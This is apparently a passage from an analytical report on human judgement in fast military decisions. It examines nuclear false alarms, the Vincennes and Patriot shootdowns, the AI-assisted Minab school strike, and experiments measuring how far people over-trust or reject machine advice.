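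Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A software change meant to catch them failed. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew the system had just produced a false warning of an attack. It took 17 minutes to end that alert.

It is unclear how close the June alarm came to the president. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. by a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported about 250 Soviet missiles and then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this call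 in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Blair's version, published by the Arms Control Association, combines the 1979 date with the faulty chip of 1980. June seems more likely, since the false data appeared at about 2:26 a.m. and a chip that inserted 2s could easily produce a figure like 2,200.

Gates and Blair both heard the story from Brzezinski years later. If it is accurate, the most senior person to hear of the alarm was also the most convinced by it. Brzezinski was at home and had only the false numbers. Brown wrote that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning because they could also see the sensor readings.

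### September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Real missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he decided within about five minutes to report a false alarm.

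Petrov had little evidence to check the warning against. Operators watching the satellites' images could see no missile plumes, but the light made it hard to be sure. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they came over the horizon. Petrov said he doubted the warning partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and partly because he knew the satellite system was new and had gone into service with faults. He was an engineer who had worked on its operating instructions. He also called his decision a gut feeling and put the odds that he was right at about 50–50. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

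Popular accounts call Petrov the man who saved the world, assuming that the Soviet Union would have launched if he had reported a real attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several sources. Petrov told the *Post* that the computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically. His judgement was therefore one input to a decision that belonged to others, and no public account shows that the alarm reached the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. But it still mattered, because the officer responsible for the warning system was telling the generals not to believe it. If he had confirmed the warning, they would have had much more reason to expect a real attack while they waited for the radars.

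They might also have been inclined to expect it. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

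### January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large four-stage rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners thought an attack might begin with one high-altitude explosion to blind their radars, so even a single missile could be a threat. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

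The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Blair and two colleagues wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that senior officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for ordering a response. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

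Others doubt that Russia came close to launching. Yeltsin's statement is evidence that the briefcase was active, but not that anyone advised him to use it, and he had a political reason to look commanding during an unpopular war in Chechnya. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who studied Russia's warning system, thought the satellites had probably helped, since they showed no launches from the American missile fields. The alarm seems to have gone higher up the chain of command than the other three, although the evidence for an attack was fairly weak. It is also the only one of the four in which the warning system correctly detected a rocket.

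### What the people had that the machine lacked

In each case, people drew on information that was not part of the warning itself. Some of it pointed in the wrong direction.

| Alarm | Second source | Knowledge of faults | Political context | Expected form of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Doubt: working sensors showed nothing | Unclear | Doubt: no crisis with Moscow | Belief: looked like a full attack |
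| 1980 | Doubt: working sensors showed nothing | Doubt: recent computer failures | Belief: tension over Afghanistan | Doubt: numbers made no sense |
| 1983 | Weak doubt: no visible plumes, radars not yet useful | Doubt: new, unreliable system | Belief: fear of a first strike | Doubt: only five missiles |
| 1995 | Doubt: rocket's path and probably satellites | Little role | Doubt: Cold War over | Belief: resembled a blinding strike |

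The second source is the only one that pointed towards doubt in all four cases. It was also decisive in both American cases, where officers were mostly choosing between two machines, a processed display and the sensors behind it. Training can make checking a second source a habit. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds. But the check also requires equipment. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other centres until after the June alarms, so training could not have let its crew see the false messages.

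Knowledge of the system's faults is harder to teach, because instructors can only teach the faults they know about. The day after the 3 June alarm, Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the cause was still unknown. Petrov's knowledge came from his work as an engineer, which suggests putting some people who understand the software on duty alongside career operators. This knowledge may be harder to acquire for machine-learning systems. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that a very accurate system can still make rare errors that no person would make, and that its workings are hard to inspect. Officers would have to check its output, which might use up the minutes it had saved.

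Training teaches crews what to expect an attack to look like, perhaps too well. The reasoning that "nobody starts a war with five missiles" led to the right conclusion in 1983, but an officer who applied it to the much larger attack displayed in 1979 would have believed the attack was real. In 1995, Russian planners had a theory that gave them reason to fear a single missile. Crews who have only practised against one kind of attack will probably mistake anything that resembles it for the real thing, and may miss an attack that looks different. Exercises could vary the attacks and include false alarms without telling the crew which is which.

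Political context has to come from current briefings, which can mislead. The National Security Archive summarises an argument by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, that the American alarms might have ended worse if relations had been more tense or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. A false alarm could well have coincided with Soviet launches. In March 1980, between the two American alarms, Soviet forces fired missiles in a training exercise, and Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers took five minutes to establish that the missiles were landing in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have detected real launches, and officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the screens.

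Training might also encourage officers to check a warning against other evidence, as one did during a less famous alarm. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. Procedure required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general onto an emergency call. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described how the officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The officer was right to doubt the radar, but by departing from the procedure he also kept the country's leaders out of a decision they might have needed to make. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether checklists could ever cover every situation and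 whether training gave officers enough balance between checklists and judgement.

### Whether people can be relied on to save the day

Brown concluded after 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way", and officials continued to describe people as the main safeguard. The four cases partly support this. People rejected every false warning, and Petrov did so when the sensor was wrong. But people had also run test software on a live warning computer, restarted a system they knew to be faulty, and failed to pass on Norway's letter. They were sometimes slow, too. The 1979 alarm took six or eight minutes to resolve, at least twice the three minutes that Blair's timeline allows for a first assessment.

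The record is also incomplete. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 to assess detections that might have been threats to North America. They listed four threat assessment conferences and none at the level that includes the president. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. That listing is probably wrong, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that same day, puts the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. NORAD kept no records of false data from computer faults before June 1980, and its staff could only estimate that such incidents occurred two or three times a year. In 1985, the GAO found that false events had continued despite the repairs. No comparable public count exists for the Soviet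 Union or any other nuclear state. Blair wrote in 2018 that presidents had received several ambiguous warnings over the previous decade or so, mostly because more countries were testing missiles. The presidents' reactions are not public, although they would be the best evidence of how leaders handle such warnings.

The more basic problem is that the cases available for study are bound to have ended well, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody to write its history, or at least a very different history. Four good outcomes are also weak evidence of safety. If each alarm had carried a one-in-five chance of a mistaken launch, all four would still have ended peacefully about 41% of the time. The many routine alarms are better evidence that crews can recognise ordinary errors in calm conditions, but weak evidence of how they would perform in a crisis. The record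 is also biased in the other direction, because writers choose the most frightening cases and sometimes exaggerate them, as the competing accounts of 1979 and 1995 suggest.

The record cannot show whether these officers would have recognised a real attack, because none has happened. Someone who called every warning false without looking at the screen would have been right in all four cases. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater also raised the possibility that an enemy might feed false data into the system before a real attack. Although the crews had dealt well with bad data, the senators doubted whether the crews could have sorted out that confusion and still responded to the attack in time.

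## Human control in fast weapon systems already used in war

Crews of conventional weapons can't assume that a warning is false, because some of the aircraft and missiles on their screens are attacking. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* held fire as an Iraqi jet approached over the Persian Gulf, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in the same waters and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

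### USS Vincennes, 1988

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that turns radar returns and identification signals into numbered tracks on screens in a windowless control room. That day the captain had to authorise any missile launch, so a human was in the loop.

On the morning of 3 July, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 10:17 Iranian time from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. It was 27 minutes late, according to the Navy's history office, as quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. The ship's radar detected it almost at once, and an operator soon reported an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A petty officer looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor,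 and got no answer. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be civilian, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him. Meanwhile, a gun jammed, and the ship turned hard so that another could fire. Near the end, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles.

In Blair's timeline, a president has about seven minutes to deliberate, but Rogers's seven minutes also had to cover detection and identification.

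The ship's recorders kept the Aegis data, so investigators could compare it with what people in the control room reported. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes how much the two differed.

| | Aegis data | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian, transmitted continuously | Military, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily | Descending near the end |
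| Speed | Rising gradually | Accelerating towards the ship |

The crew of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same flight. They judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

There is little sign that the disaster was a case of algorithm aversion, in which someone on board saw a correct figure from the machine and chose to disbelieve it. The crew thought the false code and the false descent had come from their equipment. The code may even have been a real signal from another aircraft, since the operator had apparently left the identification equipment aimed at the airport, where a military plane was on the ground. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped much, because they believed they were already trusting it.

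The Pentagon attributed the error to the crew's expectations under stress. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports the finding that Rogers and his crew were under severe stress. The country's top officer, Admiral William Crowe, said Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft was not joining the attack. Without proof that it was harmless, Rogers treated it as an attacker. The crew knew what had happened to the *Stark*, and intelligence had told them that F-14s were at Bandar Abbas. The *Sides* offers some support for the Pentagon's explanation, because its crew saw much the same data without a gun battle going on around them, but this compares only two ships. A 1992 thesis published by The Black Vault criticises earlier research on the incident for centring on stress, and examines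 organisational and contextual factors instead.

Stress explains why the crew leaned towards an attack, but it doesn't fully explain why several people reported a descent, and the displays might. Aegis showed a track's altitude as a number on a small screen, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and analysts later found that it had given the old number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's, though nobody has proved that this happened.

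Poor design probably made the errors easy to make, and expectation made the crew slow to question them. These explanations are compatible, and neither fits as well with the idea that the crew deliberately rejected what the machine showed. Preventing such errors would call for both a screen that makes altitude trends visible and practice in reading it under stress. The Pentagon faulted one officer, Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain. But the defense secretary withdrew an administrative censure when he approved the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Navy later funded a long research programme on decisions under stress.

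### Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons, while coded radio signals prompt friendly aircraft to identify themselves. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in both modes.

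On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile diving at its radar. The aircraft gave no valid friend-or-foe reply, and the battery had no data link to its headquarters because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training. The crew approved the shot, which killed both airmen. The investigators also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

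Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Scharre, a commander had only ordered the launchers to "ready", but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying them was enough to make them fire. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the Patriot's radar without hurting anyone.

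Fox News reported that Patriots also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Friendly aircraft were therefore two of the eleven targets, or 18%, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable in its review. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion. Even if only a fraction of them passed within reach of a Patriot, the system did not fire on nearly all the friendly aircraft it could have hit. Two errors made up such a large share of the engagements because real targets were so rare. Nuclear alarms in calm times are unreliable for the same reason, since real attacks are rare then too.

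The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its summary that Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a bigger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the battery's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

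Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that pointed to training as a problem. Patriot officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill in tracking everything else in the air had declined. Specialists at the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators real supervisory control and training them to a higher level of expertise than button-pressing drills provide. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had already improved the system through new hardware, new software and revised tactics and procedures. Because these changes were made together, it is hard to say how much retraining contributed.

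The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop, and the other battery had humans on the loop, but neither arrangement prevented a mistake. More human control would probably have helped the first crew only if they had also had more time, a link to headquarters, or some other way to find out what the object was. Without those, they could only accept the computer's identification or guess.

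### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff turn it into lists of targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the data company Palantir builds it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who told the press that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven is a decision-support system, and the press reports don't suggest that it launched any weapons by itself.

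Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's figure works out at one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the list long before. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but didn't give a number.

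On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

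The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to the preliminary finding of a military investigation, officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

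Later reports describe several missed chances to catch the error. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note was stored in a system with no connection to targeting, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's report that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked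 partly to staff cuts.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, and the outlet points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But if CNN's sources are right, somebody did have a reason to doubt it, because of the alerts. Bloomberg's sources describe people trusting software too much, while CNN's describe people ignoring it. The same staff could have done both, since under pressure to finish a list it is easier to accept output that lets the work continue than output that requires someone to stop and look again. That explanation is only a guess about this case, and almost all of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who may want to shift the blame.

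Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed to the strike. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, but software that works as designed can still pass a wrong database entry to an approving officer before anyone can correct it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

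The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. The investigators had submitted their report to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

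Without those findings, the most important facts about AI's role are unknown. It isn't clear whether Maven's algorithms raised the site's priority or simply displayed an entry from an old list, or whether any AI model examined images of the school. The Decoder notes that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but no public evidence shows that Claude was used for this target. It also isn't public who approved the strike, how long they looked at it, or whether they saw the alerts. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. GZERO Media cautions that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. Futurism reports that investigators were considering whether AI was to blame, while officials were already calling the strike "human error"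 whatever the investigators found.

One terrible error can show how a process fails, but not whether AI made such errors more common than they were with older methods. That comparison would also require the number of mistaken strikes among the 13,000 targets and the rate of such strikes in earlier wars.

Accounts conflict on how carefully people reviewed the output of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person, but the Israeli military said its analysts examined every target independently.

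### What carries over to a nuclear decision

A president in Blair's timeline would be in a similar position to Rogers. Both depend on what other people report about a screen, and an error introduced in the reporting looks the same as a correct reading. On the *Vincennes*, the true altitude was available in the room the whole time. A briefer's most useful habit may therefore be to say where each fact came from and whether anyone has checked it since. Workload makes this harder, because Rogers was fighting gunboats while he judged the aircraft, and a president might be boarding a helicopter or trying to reach advisers.

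The Patriot and Minab cases also show that human approval can add little. A person who approves a target after reading only the machine's output is just rereading the same evidence. People easily come to trust the machine, because it is usually right and checking takes time. Training can teach officers to ask for evidence from other sources, but they can get it only if a link to those sources already exists. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had no data link to headquarters, and the 2019 note about the school never reached the people who needed it.

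Old data is probably a greater danger in nuclear strike plans than in early warning, where sensor readings are only minutes old. The options in the president's briefcase depend on target intelligence that staff gathered beforehand, and a president would have no time to recheck it. An AI summary might make this worse by presenting a ten-year-old entry and yesterday's satellite image in equally confident wording. Showing when each target was last verified would be a simple precaution, but the ignored alerts described in the Minab reports suggest that people also need permission to stop when the date is too old.

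Staff who approve hundreds of targets can slip into routine and come to expect that the next one will be fine too. This risk doesn't apply to the president, because no president has ever faced a real nuclear attack warning. Warning officers, however, handle routine detections all the time and could become used to accepting the software's classification. Conventional crews can in principle learn from their mistakes, though the first Patriot shootdown did not prevent a second ten days later, and a nuclear war might offer no chance to learn.

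The authority to fire also differs. Rogers and the Patriot lieutenant could fire on their own judgement to defend themselves, because a missile could have killed them before they reached anyone more senior. A US warning officer can't launch nuclear weapons, so other people and sensors have time to expose a mistake. That protection mostly ends once the decision reaches the president, who has sole authority to order a launch.

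The largest difference is in the stakes. Rogers had several hundred sailors to protect, and a mistaken shot killed 290 people. By those numbers, waiting wrongly and firing wrongly were about equally bad, so under Schelling's rule he could fire if he thought an attack was about as likely as not. Under the same rule, a president would need to be 99% certain of an attack before launching nuclear weapons if a mistaken launch were 100 times as bad as a late one. An officer who has learned on a warship to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise would therefore have to unlearn that habit before advising a president.

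## Experiments on trust in machine advice

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries faced situations that nobody can rerun, so their errors don't show how often other people would make the same mistake. In an experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same decision, choose when the machine is wrong, and count how many people follow its advice.

Experiments on trust in machine advice need to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a person who rejects all advice will never make the first error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as telling a machine's correct advice from its incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Many experiments measure only part of this, which makes their headline percentages easy to misread.

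### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

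Participants first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft obscured. In the last five rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so even a careful participant could not be sure of the answer.

After each first answer, a supposed team member offered advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through them, and whether its advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

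Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn compared how often people switched with an index of their AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most rely on it about the right amount.

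The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even those from wrong to right. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. Another result suggests better judgement. Among people who got fewer than three practice pictures right, the share of AI-prompted changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

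There were also few people at the expert end of the curve. The average score on the index was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants were not assigned to learn about AI, so the curve doesn't show that teaching would move a person along it. If teaching did, a short introductory course might be worse than none, because it could leave a wary officer at the peak.

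A more basic problem is that most participants were bad at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so it seems harsh to call that a bias. A trained warning officer would have more knowledge to weigh against the machine's advice.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for very little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

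Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| AI was right and participant did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

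The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, but the AI gave wrong advice in only about half of them. Kahn and colleagues' regression uses only 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, so its estimates, in the last row, are about twice as high. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The 8.3% figure is more useful for planning a warning centre because it estimates how often a cadet would follow the AI's advice when that advice was wrong.

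Cadets and the public appear equally likely to reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues call these rejections algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to over-trust did not make them less reluctant to take good advice. The paper's counts cast doubt on this conclusion. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times to cadets and 796 times to the public. The paper counts 229 rejections by cadets and 718 by the public, which would mean that both groups rejected about 90% of correct advice. More likely, the counts include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had nothing to change.

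The cadets may also have been better at accepting corrections. They scored 77% during practice, against 52% for the public, so they probably made fewer first mistakes for the AI to correct. Yet when the AI's advice was correct, they changed their answers about as often as the public did, in roughly 11% of rounds against 10%. If their advantage during practice carried over to the timed rounds, they must have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed. Kahn and colleagues could settle this by counting only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the first answer.

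It's also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but they accept that their design cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets and the public were not randomly assigned groups. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets scored higher on AI background, at 0.41 against the public's 0.25, but in the regression that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The regression tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. Still, it gives no direct support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Selection, motivation or general military training could also explain the difference.

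Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the young people in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' attention to testing brought no benefit in this experiment, because both advisers were wrong equally often. It is still a sensible habit for an officer, but it means trusting whoever did the testing.

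The experiment could not measure the other half of automation bias, which is missing a problem when the machine gives no warning, because participants had no chance to reconsider when no advice arrived. The results therefore do not show how many officers in a warning centre would notice a real launch if their software failed to show it.

### A nuclear crisis with an AI adviser

The AI in the aircraft experiments gave right and wrong advice at random, so it was right only about half the time. Real warning software would be right nearly all the time, and its users would know that. In *AI-nuclear integration*, an EA Forum summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes an experiment in which people first saw the AI succeed.

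Each of the 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. An indicator might show nothing abnormal, or a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Two of the three groups also read risk assessments that Tao had written but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

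In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

| Group | AI's record in the first four crises | Launched in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| Reliable AI | Roughly right each time | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI with one failure | One obvious false alarm | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

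The head counts are inferred from the percentages and the total of 113. The result depends on few people, so with 11 launches among 35 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 48%. The difference between the groups is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI's assessment drew only on the 25 indicators that participants also had, and it was wrong, yet it seems to have more than tripled the launch rate. Participants may have stopped checking the indicators after four good results, or they may have read them, seen the conflict and sided with the AI anyway. Tao's launch figures don't show which happened. Training would need to build a habit of checking in the first case and give officers a reason to trust their own reading in the second.

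Participants also had to decide how much risk justified a launch, because even full trust in the AI left a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming. Across all five crises, they tended to launch once they put the risk above about 61%. Under Schelling's rule, that makes sense only if a mistaken launch is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken decision to wait. The threshold should be somewhat lower here than for missiles already in flight, because a first strike might prevent an attack and launching on warning cannot. It is still hard to believe that a president would consider the two errors almost equally bad.

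Tao lists most of the other weaknesses. In the sample, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise and 7% had expertise in nuclear security. The experiment included only one test crisis. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, so the effect may be ordinary deference to any source with a good record. Over-trust could be lower in a real crisis, because leaders might take more care when the stakes are real. It could also be higher, because officers might have years of good experience with a system instead of four short trials.

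Evidence from medicine suggests that even a fairly short run of correct advice can strongly affect professionals' judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

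### What one failure teaches

In the most hopeful result of Tao's experiment, a single false alarm from the AI brought the launch rate back to the level of the group with no AI. Tao calls this inoculation and recommends simulations that show operators different kinds of AI failure. This training would be cheap, and officers could do it before they used the real system.

However, the lesson and the test were very similar. The AI exaggerated the danger in one crisis, then did so again in the same sitting. Nobody tested whether the caution would last a month, or whether it would help against another kind of error, such as failing to report an attack.

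Participants who had seen the AI fail may also have learned to ignore it altogether. They launched about as often as people with no AI, and their risk estimates were not significantly different either. Ignoring a false warning was the right response, but this AI had been right in three of the four earlier crises, and an assessment with that record deserves some attention. The experiment needed a further crisis, in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that was hard to see in the indicators. If people who had seen a failure ignored that warning too, the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

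### What serving officers say they trust

Few of Tao's participants had any connection with the armed forces, and the West Point cadets had not yet begun their careers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who were more senior. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, regulation and effect on casualties.

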